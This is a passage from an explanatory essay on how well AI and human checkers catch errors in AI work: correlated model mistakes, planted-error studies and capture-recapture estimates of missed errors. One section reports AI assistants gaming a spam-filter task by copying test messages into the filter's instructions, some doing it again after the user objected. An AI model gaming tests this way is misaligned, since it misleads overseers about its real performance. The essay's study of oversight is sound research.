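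As the last column of the table shows, someone who wanted all 93 errors would have to read about 364 comments per paper, many of them duplicates, to find about nine planted errors in each. Litvak did not measure how many of the other comments were wrong. When there are this many comments, an AI reviewer can catch an error that no person acts on, much as overloaded human reviewers miss visible errors.

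In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) also measured false alarms and varied how obvious the errors were. They planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers on astrophysics and machine learning. A subtle numerical error might be a number that differs in its second decimal between the abstract and the main text, while a blatant one might be a set of percentages that adds up to more than 100.

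The three strongest of the twelve AI reviewers caught 57% to 73% of the subtle errors. Almost every system caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones. Two small open-weights models built for reviewing papers caught fewer than 5% even of the blatant errors. AI checkers, like people, find some errors much harder to catch than others, so their checking can also produce a selection effect.

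Good instructions mattered almost as much as the choice of model. Claude Code, an AI agent that can run programs, caught 29% of the errors in astrophysics when asked in one sentence to write a referee's report. With detailed instructions, it wrote scripts to check the numbers and caught 61%. But it never downloaded the cited papers, although it could have, and caught only 27% of the errors in citations. Skepthical, a system built by Zubeldia and colleagues, is required to read the cited papers and caught 47% of those errors.

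In machine learning, requiring the models to read the sources made no clear difference. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models could already judge many of that field's citations from memory. If so, reading the sources helps most in obscure subjects, where a model's memory is weakest.

For most systems, fewer than 10% of the comments on unaltered papers were clearly wrong. Comments on mathematics were much less reliable, with 30% wrong in astrophysics papers and 67% wrong in machine learning papers across the leading models. AI models planted the errors and did most of the judging, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper. The models in both studies date from the first half of 2026, so newer ones probably catch more errors.

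### How similar models' mistakes are

When one model checks another, it is likely to miss the mistakes it would have made itself. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how much two models' mistakes overlap. Counting how often the models agree isn't enough, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. The measure therefore allows for the agreement we would expect from two unrelated models of the same accuracy:

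κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A κ of 0 means that the models agree no more than unrelated models would, and a κ of 1 means that they always agree. To find the observed agreement on a multiple-choice question, multiply the probabilities that the two models give to each option and add up the results. The average over all questions goes into the formula. If a and b are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and each question has n options,

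chance agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b) / (n − 1)

The first part covers cases where both models are right, and the second covers cases where both happen to choose the same wrong option.

Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, always with complete certainty, and each gets 80 right. Chance agreement is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or about 65%. If both are right on 70 questions and both are wrong on 10, giving the same wrong answer on 8, they agree on 78 questions and κ is about 0.37.

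If the second model marks the first one's answers and approves each answer that it would have given itself, it approves 8 of the 20 wrong answers, a false positive rate of 40%. If the models' mistakes were unrelated, the rate would be about 7%, so a κ of 0.37 here means that the checker misses about six times as many errors.

Goel and colleagues applied the measure to 130 models and found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they compared only models from different developers. They also had nine models judge other models' answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged a small Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a large Llama model 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate.

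A bias like this may come from a judge's preference for a familiar style rather than from shared mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026), a study of models that check answers about medical images, also distinguishes general leniency from a tendency to favor one's own errors. A lenient checker will approve many wrong answers whoever wrote them, so researchers need to compare how readily it accepts its own errors and those of other models.

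*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that accurate models make more similar mistakes, as do models from the same developer or with the same architecture. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others and might also attract people, so this agreement doesn't always mean that the models share a flaw in their training. Both studies rely mainly on multiple-choice questions, which may be a poor guide to mistakes in long pieces of work.

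Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested models on longer material. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts in Korean and planted five errors in each. Two reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the 150 errors, while one by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, and the difference was not statistically significant. Much of the gain may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than from combining models from different companies.

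In the mixed pair, Claude found 56 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, including 35 that both found. If their misses had been unrelated, both would have missed about 54 errors, but both missed 65. The models therefore shared some blind spots, but each also found many errors the other missed. These numbers are rough because a program matched the reviews to the errors, mostly by location and keywords. Claude's result also varied from 29 to 56 errors across three runs, and the main comparison used the run with 56.

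A model may also overlook errors in its own work that it could recognise elsewhere. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) measured how much less often models correct an error in their own output than the same error in text from outside, and found an average blind spot of 64.5%. Starting a new session, so that the model reads its work as if someone else had written it, made no significant difference in Song's data.

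### What is left when models do the filtering

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) presents a test built from sentences that AI models had misjudged. Linguists wrote sentences in 30 languages, some correct and some with a grammatical error, and submitted only those that at least two of five models misjudged. Two other linguists reviewed each sentence. The researchers then chose 50 correct and 50 incorrect sentences per language, favouring those that the most models had misjudged. In one Finnish sentence about going to Thailand, the only error is in the ending of the country's name.

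Fifty-three models were scored on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than guessing, and negative scores are worse than guessing. The median score was −0.02, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.36. It flagged 78% of the incorrect sentences but also 42% of the correct ones.

The researchers also tested some of the models on sentences that linguists had approved but nobody had selected for difficulty, and the scores ranged from 0.68 to 0.94. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.94, up from 0.36 on the filtered sentences, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.90, up from 0.18. These models recognise most ordinary grammatical errors, so their scores on the filtered sentences alone would greatly understate their ability.

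The five filtering models did not include the strongest ones, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 helped break ties. The filter still left sentences that the strongest models also found hard, so the strongest models must share many of the five's weaknesses. When Burkert and colleagues left out sentences whose selection had depended on Google's model, Google's models scored only 0.02 higher. A Qwen model scored lowest, at −0.34, although none of the five came from its developer.

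This is a selection effect with AI checkers in place of human raters. No model was being trained, so the drop in scores cannot come from persuasion. If developers train models on AI critics' verdicts, we should expect the surviving errors to be those that AI critics miss, and switching critics will expose only some of them.

Professional linguists could still recognise the errors in these sentences, so human experts can catch some of what AI checkers miss. Ordinary raters might do less well. Many are errors that native speakers often make, which is probably why models trained on their writing accept them.

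### Choosing between research proposals

Experts can agree on the right answers in grammar and arithmetic. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests models on a less certain kind of judgement, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

With 92 pairs, a model that guesses will usually score between 40% and 60%. The best result was therefore barely distinguishable from guessing.

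The human figure also means that people would disagree with the experts' labels on nearly a quarter of the pairs, so those labels are uncertain. AI safety research requires both choosing promising projects and finding mistakes in finished ones, but these are different skills, and a model could be poor at the first and good at the second.

### Putting the pieces together

A common proposal for judgements like these is to break them into smaller questions that people can answer. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of these will still need judgement. Suppose researchers have tested a safety method on a small model deliberately trained to misbehave. Somebody has to decide how far the result applies to a much more capable model, and experts may disagree about this question even when they consider it on its own. If they misjudge it, any safety assessment that relies on the experiment could be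 wrong.

Their other objection is about how to combine the answers. In a debate about a logical argument, finding one false step is enough to refute it, but judging whether a model is safe requires weighing many uncertain results, which may depend on the same assumption, like the ten papers in the earlier example.

Suppose a model has a 50% chance of being unsafe, and ten experiments are run on it. Each experiment would always give a reassuring result if the model were safe, and would do so half the time if it were unsafe. If the experiments are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance that the model is unsafe to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one theory that has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that if it is wrong, they would give reassuring results whether or not the model was safe. Ten reassuring results would then leave about a 9% chance that the model is unsafe,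 and a hundred more from experiments that rely on the same theory would still leave it at about 9%.

Treating these experiments as independent is a mistake, but a critic that examined each one separately could miss it, because each was carried out correctly. AI critics trained similarly to the agents that ran the experiments may also accept the theory for the same reasons the agents did.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that breaking up a task is useful if the parts are easier to judge than the whole, but they say it is an open question how often this is true of safety research. They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, so that people have less to read and combine. To test whether this worked, another agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the condensed version. They also propose an exercise in which one team uses an AI agent to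 hide errors in a collection of papers and another team tries to find them with AI help.

A more hopeful reply is that human researchers have always had to combine results that share assumptions, so AI assistance only has to improve on what they manage alone. An AI system that can read all ten papers together may be more likely than a busy reviewer to notice that they rely on the same theory. Fixing the problem can then take fairly little work. In the example, a single reassuring experiment that did not rely on the theory would reduce the chance that the model is unsafe from 9% to about 5%, a larger reduction than a hundred more experiments that did rely on it could achieve.

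## How evaluators can estimate the errors nobody noticed

Evaluators cannot tell from the number of reported errors alone whether training corrected a model's errors or made them harder to notice. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on a set of questions, and people report 60 of them. After a round of training, people report 30 errors on the same questions. The model may now make 50 errors, with people still catching 60%, in which case the number of unnoticed errors has fallen from 40 to 20. Or it may still make 100, with people catching only 30%, in which case the number of unnoticed errors has risen to 70.

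More searching of the same kind may not help. *Evaluating Feedback-Driven Black-Box Processes via Stochastic Modeling and Simulation* (2026) points out that in fuzzing, the automated testing described earlier, the count of new bugs can level off because the fuzzer is stuck in one region of the program, not because it has found everything. Six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a similar warning that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

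### Checking a random sample

The most direct method is to draw answers at random, obtain gold labels for them and see which errors the checkers missed. The sample has to include answers the checkers approved, because all the missed errors are among them.

Suppose checkers approved 8,300 of 10,000 answers and rejected 1,700. Experts with plenty of time re-examine 200 of the approved answers and find 19 wrong, or 9.5%, which implies about 790 missed errors among the 8,300. They also re-examine 100 of the rejected answers and confirm that 71 are wrong, which implies about 1,210 caught errors. The checkers therefore caught about 1,210 of 2,000 errors, a detection rate of about 60%. This estimate is imprecise because the experts re-examined only 200 approved answers, and the true number of missed errors could easily be anywhere from 500 to 1,200.

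*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how much an audit can miss by skipping items that nobody flagged. Its audits of AI-labelled LinkedIn data covered 650 records, both flagged and unflagged, and estimated that 91% of the bias in the results came from records the AI should have flagged but didn't. An audit of the flagged records alone would have found only the false alarms. In the paper's test on artificial data, where missed records caused 12% of the bias, an audit of 400 records put their share at 45% and one of 1,500 records put it at 21%, so small audits can be badly wrong about where the errors are.

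A low miss rate can also mean a large number of misses when a filter excludes many reports. For *TensorBound* (2026), a study of one class of fault in the software that runs AI models, people checked 600 randomly chosen reports that an initial filter had excluded and found that 4 belonged in the study, a miss rate of 0.7%. At that rate, if the filter had excluded 40,000 reports, it would have lost about 270 relevant ones, roughly as many as the 264 the study kept.

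Random audits work worst when errors are rare, as we hope they are in a good model's output. *More Claims, Less Evidence* (2026) finds that a partial audit tells us least about a mostly correct text with a few hidden errors, and that the problem grows with the text's length. If 3 of 100 claims are wrong and an auditor checks 10 at random, the chance of finding none of the errors is 73%. With 3 wrong claims in 300, it is 90%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the auditor must check 63 of the 100 claims, or 189 of the 300. Auditing many answers together is more efficient than trying to show that each one is error-free, but it only gives an average error rate.

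### Planting known errors

Evaluators don't need to find gold labels if they insert errors on purpose and count how many the checkers catch. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested an AI checker on 15 papers containing 90 inserted mistakes. Such tests, including those in the previous two sections, measure the detection rate directly.

Evaluators can also use planted bugs to estimate how many natural ones remain. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) traces this idea to a 1972 report by Mills. Suppose a tester finds 40 of 50 planted bugs, and also 32 bugs that nobody planted. If the tester catches natural bugs at the same 80% rate, there are 32 / 0.8 = 40 natural bugs in total, so 8 remain. Musa and colleagues objected that planted bugs are much easier to find than natural ones. If the tester catches only 44% of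 the natural bugs, there are about 73 in total, so about 41 remain.

Recent tests suggest that the objection is serious. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) examined automatic checks on a model that answers questions by querying a database. The rule-based checks stopped every planted error of the kinds they were meant for, and the checks that used an AI judge stopped 70% to 90%. But the system stopped only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had produced by itself. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), twelve AI models reviewed computer chip designs and missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 planted ones (1.8%) in the same designs. The planted bugs usually changed one visible symbol, while the real ones came from AI-written code that looked right throughout.

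Planted errors are not always easier to diagnose than natural ones. In *DataTrace* (2026), which tests how well models trace faults in data systems, GPT-5 identified the cause of 43% of planted faults and 70% of natural ones, though there were only ten natural incidents. The natural faults were nearly all logic errors that produced no error message, and none of their types appeared among the planted faults. The three models tested ranked in the same order on both sets. Planting errors may therefore be a fair way to compare checkers even when it gives the wrong detection rate.

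More realistic planted errors would help, and they seem possible. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) tested whether experts could tell AI-planted bugs from natural ones and found no evidence that they could do so reliably. However, even if each planted bug looks natural, the collection can contain too many of one kind and none of another. Evaluators can only plant kinds of error that somebody has thought of, and the alien mistakes that worry Bowkis and colleagues are by definition kinds that reviewers haven't thought of. Reusing natural errors from earlier random audits partly solves this problem.

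### Waiting for outcomes

Some errors become apparent only later, when a forecast fails, a program crashes, or another laboratory can't repeat an experiment. An evaluator can save a model's work and later count the errors that have been discovered since.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) took copies of 20 open-source software projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that were already present and that the projects' maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. From the rate of fixes, they estimate that maintainers will have fixed 5,200 to 5,900 of the original bugs after five years and 7,200 to 9,400 after ten. By these estimates, the first 18 months exposed only about a quarter to a half of the bugs that maintainers would fix within five to ten years.

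Many bugs may never be found this way. AI agents searched the same copies, and most of their reports matched nothing the maintainers had fixed. But a panel of AI judges judged 84% of a sample of these reports to be real bugs, and a human grader agreed with most of the panel's clear verdicts. At the maintainers' current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs the agents reported would still be there in ten years.

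The agents and maintainers also found different kinds of errors. Wrong arithmetic or comparisons made up 19% of the agents' findings but 10% of the maintainers' fixes, while the maintainers more often fixed missing support for some kind of input. Paina and colleagues suspect that people tend to fix what visibly fails, whereas the agents find code that gives subtly wrong results. If so, relying on outcomes to reveal unnoticed errors has a milder version of the same problem, because somebody still has to notice the outcome. Waiting for outcomes is also a poor option when the error could be in the evidence that a powerful AI system is safe.

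### Scoring the same task twice

A 2026 post on the forum LessWrong proposes giving each task two scorers. The gameable scorer checks only what a user would normally look at, such as how many tests pass. The robust scorer examines how the model got its result. If training raises the gameable score by 20 points and the robust score by 3, most of the improvement is only apparent.

The developer who proposed this had asked an AI assistant to improve a spam filter by adding new examples to its instructions. The assistant copied in messages from the test set, so the filter passed more tests without getting better at recognising spam. In a small trial based on this episode, four models each attempted a similar request 20 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro copied test messages in 11 attempts and Qwen3-coder in 15. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. After the user complained that some examples were identical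 to test cases, Qwen3-coder copied test messages again in 4 of its 15 attempts, and Gemini in 1 of its 11.

The trial covered only one task with a small number of runs. A model that copies in 14% of its attempts would still have a 5% chance of not copying in any of 20 attempts. The trial also counted copying but did not measure the gap between two scores. To measure that gap, the developer suggests running each improved filter on both the known test messages and a new set.

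The method's main weakness is that it needs a robust scorer, and nobody has one for the hardest tasks. It is most useful where a good check exists but is too expensive for everyday use. Evaluators could then track the gap across successive models to see whether more capable models cheat less, because they can do the work properly, or more, because they find more ways to cheat.

### Counting from the overlap between checkers

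Capture–recapture can estimate how many errors were missed without planted errors or gold labels for a whole sample. Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some, mark them and let them go, then catch a second batch and see how many already have a mark. If nearly all do, the population is probably small.

With errors, one checker's finds serve as the marked animals. Suppose one checker finds 30 errors in a document and another, working separately, finds 24, with 18 in common. Together they have found 36 different errors. The second checker caught 18 of the first checker's 30, or 60%. If the second checker caught 60% of all the errors, then 24 is 60% of the total, and the total is

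30 × 24 / 18 = 40

So 4 errors remain that neither checker has seen.

If there were also 20 errors that neither checker could find, the two lists would stay the same and the estimate would still be 40, but the true total would be 60, with 24 errors unseen instead of 4. The estimate would include none of the 20 undetectable errors, which are the ones that matter here. If each checker had a 10% chance of catching each of the 20, the estimate would rise only to about 46.

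More generally, let N be the true number of errors, p₁ and p₂ the shares that the two checkers catch, and p₁₂ the share that both catch. For large numbers, the estimate comes to about

N × p₁ × p₂ / p₁₂

The estimate is correct if the checkers catch errors independently, because p₁₂ then equals p₁ × p₂. If they tend to catch the same errors, p₁₂ is larger and the estimate is too low. When the 20 invisible errors are included, p₁ is 0.5, p₂ is 0.4 and p₁₂ is 0.3, so the estimate is two thirds of the true number of errors.

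Software engineers have used capture-recapture for inspections since 1992. Briand and colleagues tested it on inspections of requirements documents by professionals at NASA. The estimates were usually too low, and with fewer than four inspectors no version was accurate enough to rely on. With four or five, the versions that allow some defects to be harder to find than others had a typical error of 5% to 16%. Wohlin, Runeson and Brantestam, in *An Experimental Evaluation of Capture-Recapture in Software Inspections*, also found that the basic method underestimates the remaining faults, and proposed correcting it with a factor based on experience. Calculating that factor requires past cases in which the hidden faults were eventually found. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research*, a review by Ahrefors, Thelin and colleagues, found many evaluations of the method but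 concluded that more experience of using it was needed.

*A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) applies it to undetected errors in data sets, and *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) applies it to crowdsourced software testing. In 1998, Lawrence and Giles used the overlap between search engines to estimate the size of the web. *Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) reports that a later analysis, which allowed for some pages being easier to find than others, produced an estimate about 2.5 times as large.

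Evaluators with many checkers can use a formula published by the statistician Anne Chao. If f₁ errors appear on exactly one checker's list and f₂ on exactly two, at least about f₁² / (2f₂) errors appear on no list. For example, if 12 errors were found once and 9 were found twice, the checkers missed at least about 8. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) uses an estimate of this type to evaluate language models and treats it as a lower bound.

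In *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) applied a similar estimate to reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference. They found that one reviewer raises about 6% of the issues that reviewers from the same pool would eventually raise. The estimate excludes flaws that nobody in the pool would recognise. False criticisms, however, make the number of unseen issues look larger, because two reviewers seldom invent the same flaw and so their reviews overlap less. An AI model judged that the papers themselves clearly refuted 18% of the reviewers' concrete criticisms.

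AI checkers are cheap enough to supply long lists of errors, but they tend to find and miss the same ones. Paina and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna nine times on the same software. Other models found 87% of the known bugs that all nine runs found, but only 5% of those that no run found. An estimate of unseen errors from such checkers will be much too low. Pairing a person with an AI checker should do better, though both may still overlook the same errors, such as the missing steps in Park and colleagues' experiment. A large estimate is therefore a good reason to keep looking, provided that the reported errors are real, but a small one is weak evidence that few remain.

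A related method, similar to the earlier birthday calculation, estimates how often users will meet an undiscovered error rather than how many such errors exist. If users run into bugs 1,000 times and 20 of those bugs appear only once, the chance that the next encounter involves a new bug is about 20 / 1,000, or 2%. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered* (2026) shows that this estimate is, on average, at least as high as the true chance. Again, the estimate covers only bugs that users recognise when they meet them.

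### When the gold label is wrong

Most of these methods compare a checker's verdict with a more reliable one, which can also be wrong. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics, which experts supplied with answers. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to get several wrong, but when the experts rechecked those problems, they found subtle errors in their own solutions to all but one. After they corrected these errors, Astra's answers to those problems were right, and its final score was 49 out of 50. About a month after the paper appeared, Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, gave the same model's score as nearly 90%, a figure that may date from before the corrections.

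The original answer key contained human errors. An evaluator who trusted it would have wrongly recorded several confident, plausible and very hard-to-spot errors by an advanced AI, which is what the theory of hidden errors predicts. Similarly, in *RTLReviewBench*, most models appeared to miss 30% to 50% of the bugs from one source, until an audit traced all of these misses to three faulty test items.

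As models improve, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of the answers marked wrong. Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 yes-or-no questions wrong, and the key is wrong on 5% of questions regardless of how the model answers. Grading against the key will then mark about 68 answers wrong, and 49 of those will be right. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts examined 98 physics questions from the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam on which graders had rejected a model's answers. They blamed the benchmark for 86, the grader for 4 and the model for 8.

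Rechecking only the answers marked wrong introduces a bias, because it can raise a model's score but never lower it. If the model and the expert make the same mistake, the model's wrong answer matches the answer key and nobody rechecks it. This is unlikely with the long numerical answers in *TheoPhysEval*, but much more likely with yes-or-no questions. Evaluators should therefore also recheck some of the answers marked right.

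A second check doesn't always show how many labels are wrong. When Paina and colleagues had 100 of their reference bugs rechecked, a person rejected 12 and an AI agent rejected 17, but only 6 were on both lists. Capture–recapture would estimate 12 × 17 / 6 = 34 bad labels. But that assumes every rejection was correct, and the small overlap may instead mean that many rejections were mistaken. Paina and colleagues kept all the labels.

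Reviewers sometimes disagree about what counts as an error. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited medical notes that AI products had written from recorded consultations. An AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of a set of suspected errors under strict instructions and 79.0% of the same set under lenient ones. Two clinicians later examined 13 suspected errors that the strict panel had rated important but rejected, and judged all 13 to be genuine failures. Evaluators comparing a model before and after training need to apply the same standard both times, because the effect of different instructions could easily be mistaken for a change in the model.

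### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of these methods shows why an error went unnoticed. To find out, researchers could train three versions of one base model. All three would first learn to imitate the same example answers, so that they write in the same format. One would then get reinforcement learning on quick human ratings, another would get the same amount on gold labels, and the third would get no further training.

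All three versions would answer the same new questions. Some would be about common facts and others about rare ones, and each group would include both easy-to-confirm and hard-to-confirm answers. New checkers, who don't know which version wrote an answer, would judge a random sample under the same time limit. Experts who had no part in the training would supply the gold labels. The researchers could then compare the kinds and number of errors each version makes, and the share the checkers catch. When all three versions give the same wrong answer, the researchers could see whether one version's argument convinces more checkers.

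The competing views predict different results for the version trained on quick ratings, compared with the one that had no further training:

| View | Errors | Share of errors caught | Identical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection effect | Easily noticed ones fall most | Lower | Caught equally often |
| Persuasion effect | May hardly fall | Lower | Caught less often |
| Missing knowledge | Mostly the same rare facts as before | About the same | Caught equally often |
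| Training carries over to unchecked work | Noticed and unnoticed kinds fall together | About the same | Caught equally often |

The version trained on gold labels shows whether human ratings cause the drift. If they do, because raters select which errors survive, this version should also lose the errors that quick raters miss. If missing knowledge is the cause, it should still get the rare facts wrong, unless its training rewards "I don't know". If checkers catch fewer errors from both trained versions, the cause may be something that any reinforcement learning does. Kirchner and colleagues found that rewarding only correct answers made solutions harder to follow. Both kinds of training may also remove the easiest mistakes first.

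More than one view can be right, so the size of each effect matters as well as its direction. Evaluators could estimate how much of the overall drop in detection is due to persuasion by measuring the drop on identical wrong answers.

Wen and colleagues came close to this design when they compared flawed rewards with true ones, but their reading model saw only a fraction of each story. Chandna and colleagues fixed that problem but didn't show people any of the new answers. A full study would be expensive. To distinguish a detection rate of 60% from one of 45% with reasonable confidence, researchers need roughly 170 wrong answers from each version of the model. If a model is wrong one time in ten, that takes about 1,700 questions with gold labels. Researchers would also need several training runs of each kind to rule out a fluke.

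The experiment also needs questions whose answers somebody can establish. Researchers can make such questions hard to check by giving raters three minutes for something that takes experts an hour. They can test for errors that experts share only by using questions that experts once got wrong and have since settled. But if the base model was trained on recent text, that text probably includes the correction.
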